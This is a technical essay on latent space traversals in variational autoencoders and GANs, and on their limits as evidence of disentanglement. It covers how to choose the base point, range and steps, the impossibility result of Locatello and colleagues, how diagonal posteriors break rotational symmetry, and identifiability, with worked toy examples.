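# Latent space traversals as a test of disentanglement, and their limits for text

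## Latent variables, disentanglement and the origin of the test

A latent space traversal is a way to find out what the hidden variables of a generative model do. A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs of faces or sentences from reviews, to produce new examples of the same kind. In many such models, a neural network turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image or a sentence. Each number is a latent variable. In a traversal, a researcher moves one latent variable through a series of values while holding the others fixed, and the network produces an output at each step. The researcher arranges the outputs in a row so that a person can see what changes.

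If the row shows a face that turns from left to right and otherwise stays the same, the natural conclusion is that the chosen variable controls the direction of the face. Since about 2015, machine learning researchers have offered rows like this as evidence that a model is disentangled, meaning roughly that its variables track separate properties of the data. They started with images and soon did the same with models that write sentences.

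### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the model behind most of this work. Kingma and Welling assume that each data point $x$ arises in two steps. The first draws a latent vector $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. The second draws $x$ from a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$ that depends on $z$. The decoder is the network, with weights $\theta$, that computes $p_\theta(x|z)$. In the paper's worked example, the prior is a multivariate standard normal distribution, so the latent variables are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

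Inferring $z$ from an image is much harder than generating an image from $z$, because many latent vectors could have produced the same image, and the exact distribution over them, the posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, involves an integral that can't be computed when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore train a second network, the encoder, to supply an approximate posterior $q_\phi(z|x)$. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent variable $j$. These define a distribution over the latent space, but researchers usually use only the means as the image's representation.

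Training adjusts both networks together to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards reconstruction. One encodes $x$, draws a $z$ from the resulting cloud, decodes it, and checks how probable the decoder makes the original $x$. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. Here it penalises codes that stray from the prior. With normal distributions it has a simple form:

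$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A latent variable incurs no penalty if the encoder gives it $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image, but then it carries no information about the image. Any information that reaches the decoder adds to the penalty. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the data under the model, and the gap between the two equals the KL divergence between the approximate and the true posterior.

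The penalty matters for traversals because it keeps the codes of real data in a known region. With a standard normal prior, a researcher can guess that the interesting values of a latent variable lie between about −3 and 3. But the objective doesn't refer to size, pose or verb tense, so if a latent variable matches a property that people have a name for, the match is a by-product of training.

### What "disentangled" means

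Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) built a dataset for their experiments in *β-VAE* that illustrates this idea. Each image shows a heart, an oval or a square in one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The dataset contains every combination once, 737,280 images in all. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but these five properties, the factors of the dataset, determine all of them. In a disentangled model, one latent variable would set the size without affecting position or rotation, another would set the horizontal position, and so on.

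A model can work well without disentangled variables. For example, one variable might make a shape larger while moving it to the right, and a second might make it larger while moving it to the left. Together they can produce every size at every horizontal position, so no information is missing. But neither variable controls size alone, and a person who traversed either one would see both size and position change.

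Later papers usually trace the idea of disentanglement to *Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), though its wording is looser than the version credited to it. Bengio and his coauthors observe that the factors behind real data tend to vary independently and that only a few of them change from one moment to the next. They want representations that separate these factors. They contrast this with the older aim of invariance, which means building features that ignore whatever is irrelevant to a task. Invariant features discard information, and nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up, so they recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. They leave open how to turn this into a training objective.

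The researchers who built the models defined disentanglement more precisely. Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled when single latent units respond to changes in single factors and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, adopt nearly the same definition but concede that it is simplistic because it doesn't allow for factors that are correlated or that form a hierarchy.

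To check the definition of Higgins and colleagues literally, one would change the size of the shape in the image, run the encoder, and see which latent variables move. A traversal goes the other way, changing a latent variable to see how the image changes. Some later authors define disentanglement in the traversal's direction. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) calls a model disentangled if varying one latent coordinate changes one semantic aspect of the generated samples. On that definition, a clean traversal is more an example of disentanglement than a sign of it. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues noted that the field had no formal definition that everyone accepted. They also proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data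 without built-in assumptions about models and data.

### How the traversal became the standard figure

Later papers point back to *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015) as the early example. Its model imitates computer graphics, in which a program renders an image from a compact description of a scene (the object, its pose, the position of the lamp). Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues trained a VAE with 200 latent variables both to render images and to recover the description from an image. They decided beforehand what some of the variables should mean. Each training batch of faces varied in only one respect, such as the azimuth (horizontal angle) of the head. When the azimuth varied, they replaced every latent variable except the one reserved for azimuth with its average over the batch before decoding, so that the remaining variable had to account for all the differences between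 the images.

To show that this had worked, they encoded a single face, moved the elevation variable smoothly from −15 to 15 with the other 199 unchanged, and decoded the results. They did the same for azimuth, and set the lighting variable to random values with the rest fixed. The decoder re-rendered the same face in new poses and under new light. For comparison, they trained an identical network in the ordinary way and picked the variable that varied most over a batch of turning faces. Moving that variable gave a much poorer rendering of the turn. In tests on images of chairs that the network had never seen, some chairs rotated fairly smoothly, while others jumped between a few distinct views.

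Kulkarni and colleagues had assigned a meaning to each of these variables during training, so the traversal tested only whether each variable had learned its assigned meaning. Because they knew the true angles, they could also check the result by plotting those angles against the encoder's output. The plot showed a break in the azimuth variable at the point where the face looks straight ahead, which was not obvious from the rows of faces.

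*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan et al., 2016) uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. An ordinary generator receives a vector of random noise and can mix its components in any way. *InfoGAN* adds a few extra inputs, called latent codes, and a term in the objective that rewards mutual information between these codes and the image. In practice, another network must be able to recover the codes from the image, so the generator cannot ignore them. Training uses no labels and does not specify what each code should represent.

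Chen and colleagues state the test explicitly. They vary one latent factor at a time and assess whether only one type of semantic variation results. They credit the inverse graphics paper with the same method. On handwritten digits they used one code with ten discrete values and two continuous codes. Changing the discrete code mostly switched from one digit to another, and using it as a label misclassified only 5 per cent of the digits. One continuous code tilted the digit and the other changed its width. These effects held from −2 to 2, although training used only values between −1 and 1. The same test on an ordinary adversarial network produced changes with no clear meaning. In other sets of images, varying the codes changed the pose and lighting of faces, the rotation and width of chairs, and the glasses, hair and emotion of celebrities in photographs.

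Without labels, the person looking at the row decides what it means, and can interpret it generously. Chen and colleagues note that when their generator rotates or stretches a digit, it also adjusts the thickness and style of the stroke so that the result looks natural. They count this in the model's favour, and for drawing digits they are right, but a strict reading of "only one type of variation" would count it against the model. For each factor in the figures for faces and chairs, the researchers printed whichever of five random runs most resembled the earlier supervised work. They also tuned the training settings separately for several of these factors, so the rows show what the method can find under favourable conditions, not one network that separates everything at once.

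Higgins and colleagues brought the unsupervised aim back to the VAE with a very small change. Their β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With β = 1, the β-VAE objective is that of the ordinary VAE. The objective comes from seeking the best reconstruction subject to a cap on the KL divergence, and β is the multiplier that enforces the cap. Setting β above 1 penalises information in the code more heavily and, because the prior has independent coordinates, also favours codes whose coordinates are independent. The assumption is that giving each factor its own variable is the most efficient way to describe data with independent factors. An earlier preprint, *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), had argued for similar pressures on a VAE by analogy with neuroscience.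 *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) likewise describes β as both reducing the capacity of the latent channel and making the code more factorised.

The evidence was again mostly rows of images. Higgins and colleagues encoded a picture, then varied one latent variable from −3 to 3 while keeping the others at their inferred values. In the ordinary VAE trained on celebrity faces, the variable that turned the head also changed the emotion, the gender and the presence of glasses. With β = 250, the head turned and the other features stayed mostly the same. On chairs, a single β-VAE separated rotation, width and leg style, whereas the ordinary VAE mixed width with leg style. However, large values of β gave blurrier images and could lose factors that affect few pixels.

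The shapes dataset allowed a closer look because its factors are known. A β-VAE with ten latent variables and β = 4 used one variable for each direction of movement, one for size, and two for rotation, which behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle. Higgins and colleagues plotted the encoder's response to each factor above the traversals, so a reader could compare how the variables respond to the factors with how the images respond to the variables. They call the result good but not perfect. It does not quite fit the idea of one variable per factor, because rotation took up two, and none of the five variables they name represents the choice between heart, oval and square.

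They also proposed a new use for traversals. When no labels are available, one can choose β by trying several values and looking at the traversals. On the shapes data, this choice agreed closely with the one based on a numerical score. This means that, without labels, the same kind of picture can be used first to select a model and then to demonstrate its quality.

Two papers of 2018 asked which part of the KL penalty does the work. Both consider the aggregated posterior $q(z)$, the distribution of latent codes that results from encoding the whole training set. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average KL term into three pieces:

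$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big)$$

The KL term in the VAE objective, averaged over the data, splits into three parts. The first is the mutual information between data and code. The second is the total correlation, which measures dependence among the latent variables and is zero exactly when they are independent. The third keeps each variable close to its own prior. β-VAE multiplies all three by β, so it penalises useful information along with dependence, which explains its blurry reconstructions. The β-TCVAE of Chen, Li and their co-authors applies β only to the total correlation. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective, which is equivalent when β = 1 + γ. The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation,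 which depends on the entire dataset. Kim and Mnih train a classifier to tell real codes from codes whose coordinates have been shuffled across a batch, while β-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each batch and needs no extra network. On the shapes data, FactorVAE reached a mean disentanglement score of about 0.82, against 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. Kim and Mnih point out that low total correlation is not sufficient for disentanglement, since an encoder whose output does not depend on its input also produces independent codes.

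Both papers show traversals alongside their scores. Kim and Mnih describe inspecting traversals as a popular way to measure disentanglement, and the only workable one at the time for data whose true factors are unknown. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) combine β-VAE and FactorVAE in one objective. They still vary one latent variable at a time to interpret the result, on tabular data as well as images, but they measure the change in each output feature instead of judging it by eye.

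All these figures rely on the same reasoning. A researcher starts from one latent vector, the base point, and changes a single coordinate. Suppose the decoded shape grows but keeps its position and angle. Since changing the coordinate changed only the size, the researcher concludes that the coordinate is the model's variable for size.

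## How a traversal is run and read

A researcher sets up a traversal by choosing a base point, one variable and a series of values for that variable. The outputs decoded at those values form a row. Repeating this for every variable from the same base point gives a grid with one row per variable and one column per step.

Suppose a very simple decoder draws a square, with

$$\text{size} = 10 + 2z_1, \qquad \text{position} = 20 + 5z_2.$$

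Take $z_1 = z_2 = 0$ as the base point and move each variable through −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The grid then looks like this:

| Variable | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ (with $z_2 = 0$) | size 6, position 20 | size 8, position 20 | size 10, position 20 | size 12, position 20 | size 14, position 20 |
| $z_2$ (with $z_1 = 0$) | size 10, position 10 | size 10, position 15 | size 10, position 20 | size 10, position 25 | size 10, position 30 |

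Someone who had never seen the formulas could tell from the grid that $z_1$ controls size and $z_2$ controls position. A real decoder's grid is harder to interpret, because the base point, the range and the step spacing can each change what a row seems to show.

### The base point

The base point determines what stays the same along the row. If the traversal of $z_1$ started from $z_2 = 1$, the square would go through the same five sizes but sit at position 25.

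With a VAE, researchers usually start by encoding a real example. *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* (2022) uses a random image from the test set, and *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) uses a picture of a galaxy. The reader can then compare the decoder's version with the original and judge every change against a known picture. Because the encoder returns a distribution, researchers must also choose a starting point within it. Higgins and colleagues kept the other variables at their inferred values, while Lang and colleagues drew them at random from the encoder's distribution. The difference is probably small in most cases. A variable that carries a lot of information has a narrow distribution, so a random draw lands close to the mean, and the decoder ignores variables that carry none.

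For a model without an encoder, the researcher must draw the base point from the prior. Wang and Yao (2024), in *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective*, trained a generative adversarial network on handwritten digits with one ten-valued variable intended for the digit, two continuous variables intended for rotation and width, and 62 noise variables. All 62 noise variables must stay fixed along a row, because drawing new noise at each step would change the digit independently of the traversed variable.

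One can also set every variable to zero, the mean of a standard normal prior. This requires no data and is easy to repeat, but it gives only a single point, which is sometimes unrepresentative, as a later example shows.

### The range

A range from −3 to 3 covers about 99.7 per cent of a standard normal prior. But the codes of real data often don't follow the prior closely, so this range may not suit every variable.

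Lang and colleagues distinguish three ways to set the range. The simplest is a fixed interval for all images and all variables. The second runs from $\mu_j - c\sigma_j$ to $\mu_j + c\sigma_j$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation for the image and $c$ is a constant. The third is also centred on $\mu_j$ but has the same half-width for all images and variables, for example $\mu_j \pm 1$. In their experiments, the two centred ranges were better at identifying variables that carry information. They explain that when $\mu_j$ is far from zero, a fixed range may miss the values that are probable for that image. If the encoder places an image at 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a traversal from −2 to 2 stops four standard deviations short of the mean and doesn't show what the variable does around 2.8.

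They still used some fixed ranges: −2 to 2 for handwritten digits, $\mu_j \pm 1$ for celebrity faces, and $\mu_j \pm 5$ for most of their real tabular data. For synthetic tables, they went 15 of the encoder's standard deviations to either side of the mean.

Fifteen $\sigma_j$ can be a small distance, because $\sigma_j$ measures the encoder's uncertainty about a single image, which is smallest for the variables that matter most. A public replication of β-VAE on the shapes dataset, *disentangled vae*, lists a variance of 0.0002 for the variable that controls horizontal position, which is a standard deviation of about 0.014. Moving the variable by 2.5 standard deviations would change it by only 0.035, probably too little for anyone to see the shape move.

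A range can instead follow the spread of codes across the whole dataset. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, trained several VAEs on 1.4 million images of squares, circles and triangles. They found that the codes had a standard deviation far below 1 on some variables, so they replaced the range from −3 to 3 with the smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 images, both multiplied by 1.5.

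A fixed range fails here because it can extend far beyond the actual codes. If the codes on some variable have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly all of them lie between −0.6 and 0.6. In a traversal through −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, only the middle image then shows what the decoder does with realistic values. The other six come from regions where it had little or no training. The replacement rule widens the range at both ends only if the smallest code is negative and the largest is positive. For codes between 1 and 2, it would give a range from 1.5 to 3 and leave out the codes below 1.5.

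A narrow spread across the dataset can also suggest that the variable has little effect. In *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (2019), traversals of the three variables with the largest variance changed the image a great deal, while variables 20 to 22 changed it less and variables 200 to 202 hardly at all. A variable that the decoder relies on tends to have a large variance across the dataset but a small encoder variance for each image.

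Some variables also have an effect in only one direction. In their comparison of β-TCVAE with β-VAE on celebrity faces, Chen and colleagues print the range beside each traversal and show a single direction when the attribute appears only in that direction. *Controllable Semantic Image Inpainting* (2018) reports the same behaviour for some of its factors. Choosing a range for each variable reveals effects that a common range would miss, but rows with different ranges can't be used to compare fairly how strongly the variables act.

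### Steps and layout

Too few steps can hide a change completely. Suppose the simple decoder had a third variable that rotated the square by 90 degrees per unit. The five squares at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would look identical, because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, and the reader would conclude that the variable does nothing. Steps of 0.5 would reveal the rotation. Lang and colleagues note that a coarse grid takes less computation but can obscure meaningful patterns. They used 1,000 steps on most of their datasets, which is practical because a program compares the outputs, whereas a printed row has room for perhaps ten.

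The layout varies from paper to paper. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses one row per variable, as in the grid above. Higgins and colleagues give each variable its own block, with each row starting from a different image. The rows in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) also start from different images, taken by a camera in a robot's workspace. Wang and Yao's digit grid has one row for each digit. Comparing rows shows what the variables do if each row is a different variable, or whether one variable behaves consistently if each row has a different base point.

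Many published grids leave rows out. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* shows the six most sensitive of ten variables. *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* shows the six most variable of those that correlate with the known factors, so the choice of rows depended partly on labels. Vemishetty and Arora show some of the more meaningful traversals from all the VAEs they trained. Selecting rows is a reasonable way to illustrate what a model has learned, but a reader can't tell from the selection what share of the variables is disentangled.

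### Reading the rows

A row that shows no visible change usually belongs to a variable that the decoder ignores. In the *disentangled vae* replication, five of the ten variables have encoder variances between about 0.90 and 0.95, and the table lists no property for them. With a mean of 0, a variance of 0.92 adds less than 0.002 to the KL penalty, while the variable for horizontal position adds at least 3.7. A variable that adds so little carries almost no information about the image. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2018) measured the mutual information between images of digits and each of its model's ten continuous variables, and found that it dropped to zero for the three that the model left unused.

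A flat row can have other causes, such as a range that is too narrow or steps that skip over the change. The variable's KL penalty helps to distinguish these from an unused variable. If the penalty is near zero for every image, the variable is unused. If it is large, the range or the steps are the more likely cause.

**One property changes.** Researchers hope for this result. Barin Pacela and colleagues traverse a model of rendered rooms, each containing one object, with six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and type, and the viewing angle. In the third row of their grid, only the viewing angle changes. In one row from the robot study, a cube moves along the horizontal axis. Wang and Yao consider disentanglement good if the traversed variable affects only one meaningful factor, and consider the factors still entangled if it affects more than one.

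In the first row of the grid of rooms, several properties change together, and Barin Pacela and colleagues conclude that the representation is not yet disentangled. The simple decoder would produce such a row if $z_1$ also appeared in the formula for position.

Whether a traversal passes depends on what the reader counts as one property. Higgins and colleagues list a variable that runs from an elderly man to a younger woman as one of the factors β-VAE learned from celebrity photographs. It would fail Wang and Yao's rule, since age and gender both change. But if most of the older people in the photographs are men, a model could well learn age and gender as a single direction, and someone looking for the main ways the photographs differ might accept that.

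**Two variables change the same property.** In the *disentangled vae* replication, one variable controls rotation and a second seems to, though its label has a question mark. The original β-VAE also used two variables for rotation, because angles form a circle and a single number can't represent a full circle without a jump.

Duplication also occurs when a model has more variables than the data has factors. Barin Pacela and colleagues used ten variables for the six factors of the rooms, and note that several may represent the same factor without being entangled. Vemishetty and Arora likewise accept that two disentangled variables may encode one factor. Each row then passes the test, but anyone using the variables as controls cannot keep the property fixed by fixing only one of the two.

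### Why one base point is not enough

All of these readings apply to the base point from which the row starts. In Wang and Yao's digit grid, each row fixes the digit variable and varies the rotation variable. When they trained the network without a penalty on total correlation, traversing rotation turned some of the 5s into 0s and 6s, and in the top row it changed the digit's width along with its angle. A traversal from a single digit might have revealed one fault and missed the other. With the penalty, digit and width stayed the same, although they concede that slight entanglement may remain in some images.

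Esmaeili and colleagues chose one image of each digit and moved the variable for thickness from −3 to 3. The β-VAE did not preserve the digits' identity as the thickness changed. Their own model, which has a separate discrete variable for the digit, preserved it over the whole range.

Whether a change of digit counts as a fault depends on the model. Lang and colleagues traversed a VAE from an image of a 3 and found one variable that produced 2s, 3s and 8s. Traversing another produced a slanted 1, then a 3 whose slant and curvature gradually changed. They present both as interpretable patterns. All the variables in that model are continuous, so the digit's identity must be encoded in one or more of them. Wang and Yao's network had a separate variable for the digit, so when a 5 becomes a 0 while that variable is held fixed, the network has failed to keep the digit's identity out of its other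 variables.

The simple decoder shows how a base point can hide such a fault entirely. Leave the formula for size as it was and change the other to

$$\text{position} = 20 + 5z_2 + 3z_1z_2.$$

From the all-zeros base point, traversing $z_1$ gives sizes 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 at position 20, as before, and the variable looks disentangled. From $z_2 = 1$, the same five sizes appear at positions 19, 22, 25, 28 and 31, so the square moves right as it grows. From $z_2 = -1$, it moves left, through 21, 18, 15, 12 and 9. The extra term disappears only when $z_2 = 0$, as it is at the all-zeros base point.

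Lang and colleagues guard against this by running the traversals from 1,000 images and averaging a variance score over them. A person reading rows by eye can manage far fewer, so the choice of images matters more. Useful images differ from one another in the properties that the traversal should leave unchanged. For example, ten different digits test a rotation variable better than ten similar drawings of a 5.

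## What the test takes for granted

A traversal can isolate a factor only if the model encodes that factor along a coordinate. Running traversals from many different images guards against an unrepresentative starting image, but it doesn't help if the factors lie along other directions.

### Factors along single coordinates

Take the simple decoder again, with size $10 + 2z_1$ and position $20 + 5z_2$, and replace its two variables by

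$$z_1 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The decoder becomes

$$\text{size} = 10 + \sqrt 2\,(u_1 + u_2), \qquad \text{position} = 20 + \tfrac{5}{\sqrt 2}(u_1 - u_2).$$

If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are $z_1$ and $z_2$. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means independence. The new decoder therefore draws the same squares as the old one, equally often. No collection of squares, however large, could reveal which of the two had produced it. But the traversals look quite different:

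| Variable | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (with $u_2 = 0$) | size 7.17, position 12.93 | size 8.59, position 16.46 | size 10, position 20 | size 11.41, position 23.54 | size 12.83, position 27.07 |
| $u_2$ (with $u_1 = 0$) | size 7.17, position 27.07 | size 8.59, position 23.54 | size 10, position 20 | size 11.41, position 16.46 | size 12.83, position 12.93 |

Both rows fail, although the decoder has lost nothing. Raising $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same amount changes only the size, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount changes only the position. The factors lie on the diagonals, where a traversal of single coordinates never goes. (Strictly, this change of variables is a rotation combined with a reflection, but people in the field call it a rotation.)

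The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues generalises this example. Let $z$ have at least two variables and a density that is a product of one-variable densities. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the possible values of $z$ onto themselves, for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

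A change in any one of the old variables, $z$, therefore changes all the new ones, $f(z)$. If one model generates the data from $z$, another generates the same data from $f(z)$, and a representation that is disentangled for one model is completely entangled for the other. A method that receives only the data cannot tell which model generated it. The theorem doesn't depend on the symmetry of the normal distribution. With uniform variables, for instance, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate them, and transform the results back into uniform variables.

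Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. Their theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem does show that success requires assumptions about both the method and the data. The method must prefer some solutions to others, and the preferred solutions must be the right ones for the data.

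### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of images with known factors. The six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, were all VAEs with some extra pressure towards disentanglement. The researchers trained each method at six strengths of that pressure, and at each strength they used 50 random seeds, which determine such things as the network's initial weights. Every model had the same architecture, with ten latent variables. They then used six scores to measure how well the variables matched the factors.

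On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the seed. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

They also looked for a way to pick out the good models without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and the total correlation all failed to track the disentanglement scores consistently. Finding a good setting on one dataset and using it on another also helped little. When only the seed changed, a setting chosen for its high score did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent with a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent, barely better than chance, with a different dataset and a different score. *Evaluating the Unsupervised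 Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019) concludes that even if some of the trained models are disentangled, one seemingly can't tell which without the true labels.

Higgins and colleagues proposed choosing β by having a person look at traversals, which none of these criteria involved. That might well work better, but the person already knows what size and position are and favors models that separate them. This is a form of supervision, even without written labels. Locatello and colleagues point out that true factors may be hard to identify in data that people find harder to interpret than images.

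In another result relevant to base points, stronger pressure made the codes sampled from the encoder less correlated with one another, as intended. But it generally made the encoder's means, which are the usual representation, more correlated.

### Why VAEs often align anyway

Rotating the latent space makes no difference to the data, yet VAEs sometimes produce clean rows. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this to a detail of the encoder. The paper proves that with a standard normal prior and an unrestricted encoder, rotating the latent space leaves the VAE objective unchanged. But in practice the encoder returns one standard deviation per variable and no correlations, so the cloud of codes around each image can stretch along the axes but not diagonally. This restriction, called a "diagonal posterior", breaks the symmetry.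 Rolínek and colleagues call the result an accident because they assume that researchers adopted the restriction for computational convenience.

The square shows how. Suppose the reconstruction error is the squared error in size plus the squared error in position, and the encoder adds noise with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ to the two codes. In the original decoder, the noise causes an expected error of

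$$4\sigma_1^2 + 25\sigma_2^2 \;\geq\; 20\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

When the noise is small, the KL penalty depends on it almost entirely through the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$, so fix that product at 0.01. The lowest possible error is then 0.20, and the encoder reaches it by coding position more precisely than size, since errors in $z_2$ do more damage. In the rotated decoder, each variable affects both properties, and the expected error is

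$$14.5\,\sigma_1^2 + 14.5\,\sigma_2^2 \;\geq\; 29\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 ,$$

or at least 0.29. For the same penalty, the rotated decoder loses more to noise, so training favours the original. An encoder with correlated noise could tilt its cloud and bring the error back down to 0.20, and the preference would disappear. In Rolínek and colleagues' own example, a 45-degree rotation raises the minimum error from 24.5 to 52.4 in units of a constant.

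Their experiments support this. On the shapes dataset, a β-VAE had a mean disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they allowed the encoder correlated noise, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with no noise. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports the same symmetry breaking in a simpler linear model.

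*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a more flexible one and changed nothing else. One standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 for the shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 for rendered rooms. A flexible encoder can match the prior better, so the scores should have risen if independence between the variables produced disentanglement. This counts against the view that a low total correlation is enough by itself to produce disentanglement.

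The mechanism depends on size and position affecting the output by different amounts. If position had a coefficient of 2 instead of 5, their effects would be equal, the minimum error would be 0.08 before and after rotation, and training would not favour either version. Even when the effects differ, Rolínek and colleagues prove only that VAEs favour local orthogonality, meaning that near each code, different latent variables change the output in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most.

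The main directions of local variation in a dataset need not match its factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argue in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that the two happen to coincide in the standard datasets. To test this, they altered every image slightly, keeping all the factors but changing those directions. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that instead relies on the order of images in time did as well as before. I think this is the strongest evidence that clean traversals on these benchmarks depend on the data as much as on the model.

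### When the coordinates are unique

Theorists ask under what conditions the data determine the factors. A model is identifiable if any two versions of it that generate the same data have the same factors, though the factors may be reordered and individually rescaled. Several results from 2025 and 2026 establish identifiability by restricting how the factors affect the output.

Simon and colleagues require the directions produced by small changes in different latent variables to be orthogonal everywhere. In the original square decoder, a small change in $z_1$ moves (size, position) in the direction (2, 0), and a small change in $z_2$ moves it in the perpendicular direction (0, 5). In the rotated decoder, the directions are $(\sqrt2, 5/\sqrt2)$ and $(\sqrt2, -5/\sqrt2)$. Their inner product is 2 − 12.5 = −10.5, so the requirement excludes the rotated decoder. If both coefficients were 2, the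 rotated directions would also be perpendicular, and the requirement wouldn't exclude the rotation. Their theorem for independent factors therefore allows at most one normally distributed factor, so it doesn't cover the square, which has two.

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* notes, citing earlier work, that orthogonality alone isn't enough in general. Simon and colleagues also exclude effects that belong to several factors jointly but to none separately. The *Pushforward* paper instead adds the condition that the strength of each variable's effect does not depend on the other variables. It proves identifiability for VAEs with normal factors if the factors are distinguishable in a technical sense. But the proof assumes that the trained decoder meets the conditions, which diagonal posteriors encourage only on average and only where the encoder places codes. This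 may be why VAEs disentangle so unreliably. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) still describes the understanding of identifiability through orthogonality as incomplete.

The theory of Barin Pacela and colleagues recovers only the interval that a factor's value falls into, such as small, medium or large. It works for any smooth invertible decoder, but it requires the density of the factors to have sharp jumps at fixed values of each factor, whatever the values of the others.

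### Models whose factors lie off the axes

Some models have no diagonal posterior, so there is no reason to expect the factors to line up with their latent coordinates. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, studied several models that match the aggregated posterior to the prior. They used labels to look for each factor's direction. For object size, for example, they encoded many images that shared one size but varied in everything else, and took the direction in which the codes varied least. They repeated this for other sizes and combined the results.

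One such model, the AVAE, scored 0.08 along the coordinates and 0.67 along the directions found when tested on rendered rooms, on a scale where 1 means that each factor has its own variable. The β-TCVAE, which has a diagonal posterior, rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. Traversals along the AVAE's new directions changed one factor each, except that the object's colour varied slightly with its shape. An ordinary traversal would have led a reader to reject the model that separated the factors best. On the simpler shapes dataset, however, the AVAE rose only from 0.02 to 0.20, so misaligned axes were not its only problem there.

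A factor may also need more than one direction. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) assign each factor a group of variables instead of a single variable, for video, audio and time series. In one procedure, they swap a group between two examples, decode the results and have a trained judge identify which factor changed. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) prove identifiability for factors with several dimensions, though the coordinates inside each factor remain arbitrary.

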